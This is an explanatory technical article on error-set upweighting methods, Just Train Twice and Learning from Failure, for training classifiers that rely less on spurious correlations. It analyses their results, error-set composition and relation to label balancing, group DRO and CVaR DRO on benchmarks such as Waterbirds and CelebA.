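# Error-set upweighting: Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, and what happens when the identifying model overfits

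## What problem are these methods meant to solve?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or "toxic" to an online comment. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on correctly labeled examples. Sometimes a feature unrelated to the task is correlated with the label in those examples but not in general, which is called a spurious correlation. A network that relies on this correlation has learned a shortcut, and it gives wrong answers where the correlation doesn't hold.

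*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers in the images. These markers tracked how common pneumonia was at each hospital, so the detector could do well without using the lungs. Researchers call this failure shortcut learning, simplicity bias or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up other signals), and they mostly cite work within their own community.

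Error-set upweighting is a family of methods for training classifiers that depend less on shortcuts. The two best known are *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). Both try to find the training examples that contradict the shortcut, without anyone having to point them out, and then give those examples more weight.

### High average accuracy, poor accuracy on a group

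The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so very few birds appear against the other background. The table shows the accuracy that Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, measured for an ordinarily trained network on new images of each of the four combinations of bird and background.

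| Combination | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Test accuracy (Kumar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 93.6% |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would look excellent if judged by average accuracy alone, because it would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly. It would misclassify all of the other 240.

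Real networks use the bird to some extent, but they show the same pattern. Kumar's network misclassified about 7 of the 2,255 landbirds on land and about 274 of the 642 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds of each type evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare combinations would have enough images to measure. The network's accuracy on that test set is 85.8%. Sagawa and colleagues report averages weighted by the training shares, which gives the same network about 97.0%. The weighted figure estimates accuracy on new data with the training set's proportions, so errors on the rare combinations barely lower it.

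With ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination. Liu and colleagues chose their training settings to suit the worst combination, and got the same average but 72.6% on the worst. Because baselines differ this much, a ten-point improvement over one team's baseline may be no improvement over another's.

### Definitions

Write x for the input, y for its label and a for the spurious attribute, the feature that goes along with the label in the training data. In Waterbirds a is the background. A group g is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so each row of the table is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy of a classifier f on the group where it does worst:

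$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\left[f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\right]$$

For the classifier that reads only the background, this number is zero.

Nam and colleagues divide the data more coarsely, into bias-aligned examples, which the shortcut classifies correctly, and bias-conflicting examples, which it classifies wrongly. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are bias-aligned, while the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are bias-conflicting. "Bias-conflicting" therefore covers both rare groups, but worst-group accuracy depends on only one of them.

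### Why ordinary training leaves the gap

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the right label, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss over the n training examples small. If group g has n_g examples and average loss L_g(θ), the same average splits up by group:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

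The overall average loss weights each group in proportion to its size. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, so a given reduction in the average loss on the first group lowers the objective about 62 times as much as the same reduction on the second. A rule can therefore have a low overall loss if it works well on the large groups and fails on the small ones.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a large network trained for long enough fits every training example. The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the Waterbirds training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and still got 40% of new waterbirds on land wrong. The groups differ in how well the fit carries over to new images. The usual interpretation, which *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) also adopts, is that the network classifies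 most images by their background and memorises the rest. Memorising an example means fitting it through details peculiar to it instead of a pattern it shares with others, so memorising one waterbird in a bamboo forest does little to help the network classify another.

### The other benchmarks

Five more datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict whether the hair is blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and on that group the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues fell to 41.1% accuracy, against an average of 94.8%. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that only 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, and that non-blond women are the largest group, at 71,629. Predicting that a man is not blond is therefore a very good shortcut on this data, but predicting that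 a woman is blond would usually be wrong. This means that CelebA, unlike Waterbirds, does not divide neatly into a large aligned majority and a small conflicting minority.

In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences, negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are much more common in contradictions. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

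In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with the two labels gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

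The remaining two datasets are artificial, and Nam and colleagues use both. In Colored MNIST, each of the ten handwritten digits has its own colour, and between 95% and 99.5% of the training images follow this pairing. At 99.5%, about 300 of the 60,000 training images break it. The ColorMNIST of Pezeshki and colleagues is a different dataset with two classes and a much weaker link between colour and label, so results on the two are not comparable. Corrupted CIFAR-10 does the same with small photographs of ten kinds of object, pairing each kind with a type of image damage such as fog, frost or pixelation. On both datasets, Nam and colleagues mainly report accuracy over a test set in which every pairing is equally common, which is a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy.

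### Group DRO, and what group labels cost

If someone has recorded the group of every training example, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss. If the 56 waterbirds on land have high loss, their group gets more weight despite its small size.

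Changing the objective is not enough by itself. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the maximum and average losses are both near zero and the two objectives barely differ. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO under standard settings had exactly the same worst-group accuracy as ERM, 41.1%. Group DRO did better once they kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalizing large parameters. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ERM. Adjusting for the fact that small groups generalize less well raises group DRO to 91.4%, which Liu and colleagues treat as the ceiling for methods that have no group labels on the training data.

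The difficulty is getting the group labels, though in most of the benchmarks this looks easy. Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA comes with 40 recorded attributes per face, and a search for four negation words is enough to label MultiNLI. CivilComments is closer to what a practitioner would face. Its identity labels come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), in which crowd raters were asked which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities each comment mentioned. A word search would have missed phrases like "same-sex marriage". The labelling covered only part of the collection. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) counts 448,000 comments with both toxicity and identity labels, and adds 1,551,515 that have no identity labels.

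Someone has to identify the spurious attribute before anyone can label it, and that is probably harder than the labelling itself. Nam and colleagues note that the workers who label the data need a clear understanding of the bias, and that finding a bias can take careful experiments on trained models. Pezeshki and colleagues add that people may not notice the patterns that mislead a network, so human labels can be expensive and still mark the wrong thing.

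However, the labels need not be perfect. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Since approximate groups recover that much accuracy, it is reasonable to ask whether a program could produce them.

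### Who has group labels, and on what data

Claims that a method "needs no group labels" can mean different things. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, separates three situations, and the distinction matters for nearly every result in this field.

In the case with the most information, group labels exist for both the training data and the validation set, the examples engineers hold back from training and use to choose settings such as the learning rate. Standard Group DRO falls into this case.

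Labels may instead exist for the validation set only. Just Train Twice works under this assumption, as does Learning from Failure in Liu and colleagues' comparisons. This requires fewer labels, since the validation sets in their four benchmarks are between 2 and 10 times smaller than the training sets, but someone must still know which attribute to label. Waterbirds also makes validation easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set too, so the 1,199 images include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with about 14 if the set had the training set's proportions.

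Finally, a method may have no access to group labels at all, which Yang and colleagues call the hardest and most realistic setting. Methods that need groups must then use the class labels instead, treating all waterbirds as one group. Researchers still use group labels on the test set to score the result.

### Two models in place of labels

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure use a model's failures in place of group labels. They train one network, the identification model (Learning from Failure calls it the biased model), in a way that should make it rely on the shortcut. A network that classifies birds by background will misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its errors or high losses point to the bias-conflicting examples without background labels. In Just Train Twice, the misclassified training examples form the error set. A second network, the final model, is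 the one people use, and it trains with more weight on the examples that the identification model got wrong. Both methods depend on the identification model having learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions. If it classifies all 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, the error set is empty.

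## How does Just Train Twice work, and what does it upweight?

Just Train Twice, or JTT, consists of two ordinary training runs with a selection step between them. Liu and colleagues leave the network and the loss function as they are. They change only how often each example appears in the second run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the identification model on the full training set with ERM for T epochs, then stop. An epoch is one pass through the data.
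2. Run the identification model on the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples are the error set E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ_up times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set with ERM. It doesn't inherit anything the identification model learned.

Write f_id for the identification model. The error set is

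$$E=\{(x_i,y_i)\ :\ f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

and repeating its members λ_up times amounts to minimising

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. Selection is all or nothing. With λ_up = 100, an image that the identification model gets narrowly wrong counts a hundred times, and an image that it gets narrowly right counts once. With λ_up = 1 the second run is plain ERM, and the same is true for any λ_up if the error set is empty.

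### The settings

Liu and colleagues tried a few values of T and λ_up on each dataset and kept the pair whose final model had the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the images and BERT, a language network, for the text. Both were pretrained on large general datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Stopping time T | Upweight factor λ_up | Maximum length of final training |
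|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 60 epochs | 100 | 300 epochs |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 1 epoch | 50 | 50 epochs |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 2 epochs | 6 | 5 epochs |
| CivilComments | BERT | 2 epochs | 6 | 5 epochs |

The sample commands in Liu and colleagues' released code differ slightly. For instance, they use a factor of 4 on MultiNLI and only 3 epochs of final training on CivilComments.

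Sixty epochs on Waterbirds still counts as stopping early, partly because the dataset is about 34 times smaller than CelebA. Sixty passes through Waterbirds process less than twice as many images as one pass through CelebA. The Waterbirds identification model also learns very slowly, with a learning rate 100 times lower than the ERM baseline's and a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger. An ordinary network would fit nearly every training image in 60 epochs, but this one still makes a few hundred mistakes. Worst-group accuracy drops if T, the number of epochs, is much below 40 or much above 60.

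### Results on the four benchmarks

Each cell of the table shows the worst-group accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured, with average accuracy in brackets. CVaR DRO, explained at the end of this section, concentrates training on the examples with the highest losses.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO (uses training group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
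| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

On every dataset, JTT has the highest worst-group accuracy of the four methods that don't use training group labels. It improves on ERM by an average of 16.2 points, with gains ranging from 4.7 points on MultiNLI to 33.9 on CelebA. JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO: 75% on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments.

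That headline number has changed between versions. Liu and colleagues put it at 85% in the abstract in the conference proceedings and at 73% in the slides of their conference talk. The baselines in the slides also differ, with CVaR DRO at 69.5% on Waterbirds instead of 75.9% and Learning from Failure at 70.6% on CelebA instead of 77.2%. Since the same team got results six points apart for the same method on the same data, small differences between methods in the table probably mean little.

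JTT lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 on CelebA, with a mean drop of 4.2 across the four datasets. Group DRO loses less than JTT on three of the four, so some of JTT's loss comes from not knowing the groups.

Other teams have reported similar results on the image datasets. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, ran the published code with three random seeds and got worst-group accuracies of 86.8% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CelebA. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports 83.1% and 81.5%. The text results are less consistent. Li and colleagues got 68.1% on MultiNLI, which is no better than ERM, and 77.7% on CivilComments, which is eight points above the original figure and also above group DRO. They note the difference from the original but don't explain it.

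### What is in the Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues used the training group labels, which the method itself never uses, to check whether the error set contains the exceptions to the shortcut. They measured the error set's recall and precision for the worst group on each dataset, meaning the one where the ERM baseline does worst on test data. Recall is the fraction of the group's training examples that end up in the error set, and precision is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group.

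On Waterbirds, the worst group is waterbirds on land, which the error set identifies with 87.5% recall and 19.1% precision. Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set.

The paper doesn't report the error-set counts, but these figures are enough to reconstruct them. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and 87.5% of 56 is 49. If those 49 images are 19.1% of the error set, the whole set has about 257 images. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 27% of the error set, or 69 images. The same calculation gives 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. The four counts add up to 258 instead of 257 because the published figures are rounded, and each count could be off by one or two.

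| Group | Training images | Enrichment | Images in error set (estimated) | Fraction of group selected | Share of first training | Share of second training (λ_up = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37.5% | 3.8% | 23.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 12.9% | 22.0% | 47.9% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% | 73.0% | 12.8% |

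The last column comes from counting repetitions. The 49 selected waterbirds on land appear 100 times each and the other 7 appear once, for a total of 4,907 appearances. JTT is slow because the new training set has 30,337 examples, counting repetitions, which is 6.3 times as many as the original. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training* reports that JTT's total training time is five to six times that of ERM.

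The identification model is mediocre at detecting bias-conflicting examples. It misses 122 of the 240, and nearly all of those it misses are landbirds on water. Of the 258 images it selects, 140 (54%) are bias-aligned.

Even so, repeating these 258 images a hundred times removes most of the correlation between bird and background. In the original training set, 85% of the images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. In the second training set, the figures are 67% and 56%. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the original set but only 61% of the second, so relying on the background would help the final model much less. The same shift probably explains the loss of average accuracy, since landbirds on land drop from 73% of the training data to 13%.

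### Why most of the set is bias-aligned

Liu and colleagues think label imbalance is the reason so many waterbirds on water are in the error set. Only 23% of the training images show a waterbird, so an uncertain model does better by predicting "landbird".

The fractions selected from each group fit this explanation well. The identification model misclassifies 87.5% of waterbirds on land, where both the background and the rarity of the label point to the wrong answer. It misclassifies 37.5% of landbirds on water, where only the background is misleading, and 12.9% of waterbirds on water, where only the rarity of the label is. Landbirds on land have neither problem, and the model gets almost all of them right. Waterbirds on water still make up over half the error set because the group is large, while there are very few waterbirds on land.

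In their talk, Liu and colleagues offered a further explanation, which is that the waterbirds on water that end up in the error set tend to be ones where the water isn't obvious in the picture. For a network that relies on visible water, such an image is effectively an exception, even though it is labeled as a waterbird on water. The two explanations could both be true.

Not every method of finding exceptions favours the rare label. Kumar uses a fully trained network and flags the images whose predicted label changes when they are blurred. By the published percentages, the bias-aligned images it flags include about 255 landbirds on land and only 37 waterbirds on water. The surplus of waterbirds in JTT's error set therefore comes from how JTT selects images.

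In one test, Liu and colleagues removed every waterbird on water from the error set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though the removed images were all bias-aligned. A possible reason is that background would predict the label again, this time in the opposite direction. If λ_up stays at 100, waterbirds on water fall to about 6% of the second training set, while landbirds on water rise to 42%. Only 13% of the images with water then show a waterbird, compared with 56% of the images with land.

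A baseline in Liu and colleagues' appendix is stronger evidence for the same point. It uses the true group labels to upweight only the bias-conflicting examples. If JTT worked only by finding those examples, it should do no better than this baseline, but the baseline reached just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT. The CelebA result is not surprising, because nearly all the bias-conflicting examples there are non-blond women, so the baseline puts 98% of the extra weight on the group that was already largest.

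Detecting more of the bias-conflicting examples seems to help a little. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training* clustered the network's outputs, which missed fewer of these examples than JTT does, and applied JTT's repetition scheme to the resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, compared with 83.1% for JTT, but both figures varied by about 3.5 points between runs.

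### Do the particular images matter?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the specific images in the error set matter or only the mix of groups. They replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86%. They concluded that the exact examples don't seem to matter.

An experiment in Liu and colleagues' appendix seems to contradict this. They sorted the images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pools, then replaced images in the error set with random ones from the same pool. Worst-group accuracy fell slightly when they replaced the bias-conflicting images and a lot when they replaced the bias-aligned ones. They took this as evidence that JTT finds particularly informative examples.

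Looking at how each replacement changes the labels helps reconcile the two sets of results. The bias-aligned pool has 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds. The error set's 140 bias-aligned images include about 136 waterbirds, but a random draw of 140 from the pool would include only about 32, so the replacement changes the error set's label balance as well as its individual images. The table gives the expected share of waterbirds in each version of the error set, calculated from the reconstructed counts.

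| Change to the error set | Waterbirds' share of the set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 86.7% |
| Exchange each image within its group | 72% | 86% |
| Redraw the bias-conflicting images | 63% | Slightly lower |
| Redraw the bias-aligned images | 32% | Much lower |
| Redraw both | 23% | Low |
| Use random training images instead | 23% | Low |

Worst-group accuracy falls as the share of waterbirds falls. Liu and colleagues mention label balance as a possible cause, and these numbers make it the most likely one. It doesn't explain everything, because average accuracy was also low in the last two tests, and returning to the original label balance shouldn't cause that by itself.

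The within-group exchange also can't show much about the worst group, waterbirds on land. The error set already contains 49 of the 56 images in that group, so any other set of 49 would share at least 42 with it. The experiment can show that it hardly matters which waterbirds on water JTT repeats, which counts against the idea that the ones without obvious water are especially useful.

### How much of the effect is label balancing?

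On the other datasets, the error set depends even more on the label. The CelebA error set, reconstructed in the same way, has about 14,000 faces, of which roughly 76% are blond women and 9% are blond men. Blond people make up 15% of the original training set and would make up about 72% of the second training set.

The clearest case is CivilComments, where the error set is more or less the toxic class. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, count 11.3% of the training comments as toxic, so a set of only toxic comments would have an enrichment of about 8.8. The eight groups of toxic comments, one for each identity, all have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, and the eight groups of non-toxic comments are all below 0.1. The identification model therefore classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, whichever identity it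 mentioned. Repeating the error set six times brings toxic comments up to about 42% of the data.

The MultiNLI error set is hardly selective. For the worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, its recall is 67.1% and its precision is 2.2%, which implies that it contains about 30% of the training set. MultiNLI is also where JTT gains least over ERM, and it is the only one of the four datasets with balanced labels.

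Balancing the labels directly might work as well as Just Train Twice. It needs no identification model and no group labels on the training data, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes it as surprisingly powerful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it matches group DRO on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on all four datasets, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times.

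| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Balanced labels | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

Balanced labels do about as well as JTT on three datasets and seven points better on CelebA, although JTT's results on CelebA varied by almost eight points between runs. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training*, however, reports 62.8% for balanced labels and 83.1% for JTT on Waterbirds.

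The disagreement is mostly about how well ERM does on its own. Balancing the labels added less than a point to ERM on Waterbirds in both comparisons, but one team's ERM started at 85.5% and the other's at 62.6%. Idrissi and colleagues had searched so widely for good ERM settings that JTT could add almost nothing. On CivilComments, balanced labels gave the same six-point gain as JTT, so JTT is probably just balancing the labels there in a way that takes more compute. On Waterbirds it must be doing something more, at least when the ERM baseline is weak. Balancing the labels alone would leave 95% of the birds of each type on their usual background, whereas in JTT's second training set a quarter of the waterbirds are on land and almost two thirds of the landbirds are on water.

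### Why JTT selects its examples only once

JTT gives extra weight to examples with high loss, and it was not the first method to do so. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the fraction α of examples where the loss is highest. CVaR DRO trains a single model to make this quantity small:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta)=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1$$

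The q_i are weights on the training examples, each at most 1/(αn), so the maximum gives that weight to the αn examples with the highest losses and zero to the others. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, made this practical for large datasets by choosing the weights within each small batch instead of over the whole training set. Liu and colleagues adapted this version for their comparison. On Waterbirds, with batches of 64 and α = 0.2, each step trains on roughly the 13 images with the highest losses.

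In theory this is an attractive way to protect groups that nobody has labelled. If a group has at least αn members, the weights can be spread evenly over it, which gives the group's average loss. J_CVaR is the maximum over all permitted weights, so that average can't exceed it. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound and a similar one for a related objective.

In practice, CVaR DRO did poorly, improving worst-group accuracy over ERM by only 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 on MultiNLI. One reason on Waterbirds may be the choice of α. The bound covers waterbirds on land only if α is at most 1.2%, but Liu and colleagues tried only 10%, 20% and 50%. The best of these was 20%, at which the bound covers only the two common groups. On CelebA, they did try an α equal to the smallest group's share, and it worked best, but the result was still 16.7 points below JTT.

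A deeper limitation of the CVaR objective is that it depends only on the losses, not on which groups they come from. If the loss counts mistakes, a classifier that makes 240 mistakes, all on the rare groups, has the same CVaR as one that spreads 240 mistakes evenly across groups. Reducing CVaR then means making fewer mistakes overall, which ERM already aims to do. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) makes this argument and concludes that CVaR training has no advantage over ERM in classification.

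Outliers are another problem for CVaR DRO. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR DRO was less accurate than ERM and that its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 hardest-to-fit examples from the 5,049 in the training set, CVaR DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable again but affected ERM only slightly.

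Liu and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that the set of high-loss examples keeps changing. At some points in training on Waterbirds, CVaR DRO upweighted only 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT upweighted 87.5% of them throughout. On CelebA, CVaR DRO upweighted 13% of the blond men and JTT about 95%.

The Just Train Twice paper tested this explanation by making JTT behave more like CVaR DRO. It trained an identification model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs as usual, but during the second training it recomputed the error set every K epochs from the final model's own mistakes. It retuned the other settings for each K.

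| Error set recomputed every | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Recomputing the error set every 10 or 20 epochs loses most or all of the gain over ERM. A likely reason is that the final model soon learns images it has seen a hundred times per epoch. Those images then leave the error set and lose their extra weight, and the model's current mistakes replace them. By then the model relies less on the background, so its mistakes are a weaker guide to which images contradict the shortcut. Group DRO also changes its weights throughout training, but it moves weight between fixed groups, so a waterbird on land keeps its group's weight even after the model has learned that image.

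Replacing the error set hurts when the final model hasn't had time to learn from it. Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical, but recomputing it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly better than never recomputing it.

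## How does Learning from Failure work?

Learning from Failure, or LfF, changes its weights at every training step. Unlike the JTT variant that recomputed its error set from the final model's mistakes, it keeps a separate biased model that is meant to stay biased throughout. The final model, which Nam and colleagues call the debiased model, trains alongside it from the first step to the last, on small random batches of the training set. Each batch of 256 images goes through four steps:

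1. Both networks process every image and output a probability for each possible label.
2. The biased model updates its parameters using generalised cross-entropy, a loss function that puts little emphasis on images whose correct label has a low probability.
3. Each image gets a weight between 0 and 1 from a comparison of the two networks' losses. The weight is high if the biased model has the higher loss.
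4. The debiased model updates its parameters using ordinary cross-entropy, with each image's loss multiplied by its weight.

### The loss that keeps the first network biased

Let p be the probability that a network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −log p. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a broader family of losses:

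$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As q approaches 0 this becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, which is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=-p^{\,q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}=p^{q}\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right)=p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

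The new loss therefore multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q. At q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues use, an example with p = 0.9 keeps about 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps about 20%.

An easy example doesn't necessarily have a larger gradient than a hard one under generalised cross-entropy, because ordinary cross-entropy gives hard examples much larger gradients. A network computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies this by p^q, giving p^q(1 − p).

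| Probability of correct label, p | Gradient under cross-entropy | Fraction kept at q = 0.7 | Gradient under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.0% | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20.0% | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61.6% | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 92.9% | 0.093 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.010 |

Under cross-entropy, an example whose correct label has probability 0.1 has nine times the gradient of one at 0.9. Generalised cross-entropy cuts this to about twice, and an example at 0.01 has less than half the gradient of the one at 0.9. In Colored MNIST, an untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of around 0.1. As the network starts to predict from colour, it gives a lower and lower probability to the correct label of a digit in the wrong colour. The gradient from that image then shrinks from 0.18 towards zero, so the image does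 less to correct the network. The gradient never quite reaches zero, so the network can still learn the exceptions slowly.

Zhang and Sabuncu designed generalised cross-entropy for training on data where some labels are wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy puts the most emphasis on the examples that the network fits worst, which leads it to memorise the wrong labels. Generalised cross-entropy puts less emphasis on those examples. To a network that classifies digits by colour, a 7 in the usual colour of the 3s looks just like a mislabelled 3, so the loss neglects it too. Nam and colleagues use the loss to find these neglected examples.

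A larger q gives hard examples less weight, but it also makes learning difficult. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with the q = 1 loss for 2,000 epochs and never got above 38.3% accuracy. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

### The relative difficulty weight

Write CE_B and CE_D for the cross-entropy of the biased and debiased models on an image. The weight of the image is

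$$W=\frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B+\text{CE}_D}$$

For example, early in training, the biased model might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for an image of a 7 in its usual colour, but only 0.01 for a 7 in the usual colour of another digit. The debiased model does not yet give a confident prediction for either image.

| Image | Biased model's p | Debiased model's p | CE_B | CE_D | Weight W |
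|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in its usual colour (bias-aligned) | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.511 | 0.019 |
| 7 in another colour (bias-conflicting) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.605 | 1.609 | 0.741 |

The exception has 38 times the weight of the ordinary image. No weight can exceed 1, so LfF works mostly by lowering the weight of bias-aligned images, whereas JTT raises the weight of its error set. The exceptions' share of the total weight therefore depends on how confident the biased model is on the bias-aligned images. If 1% of the images are bias-conflicting and every image has the same weight as the example of its type, the exceptions carry 28% of the total weight. If the biased model gave the correct labels of the aligned images a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.99, those images would each have a weight of 0.171 and the exceptions' share would drop to 4%.

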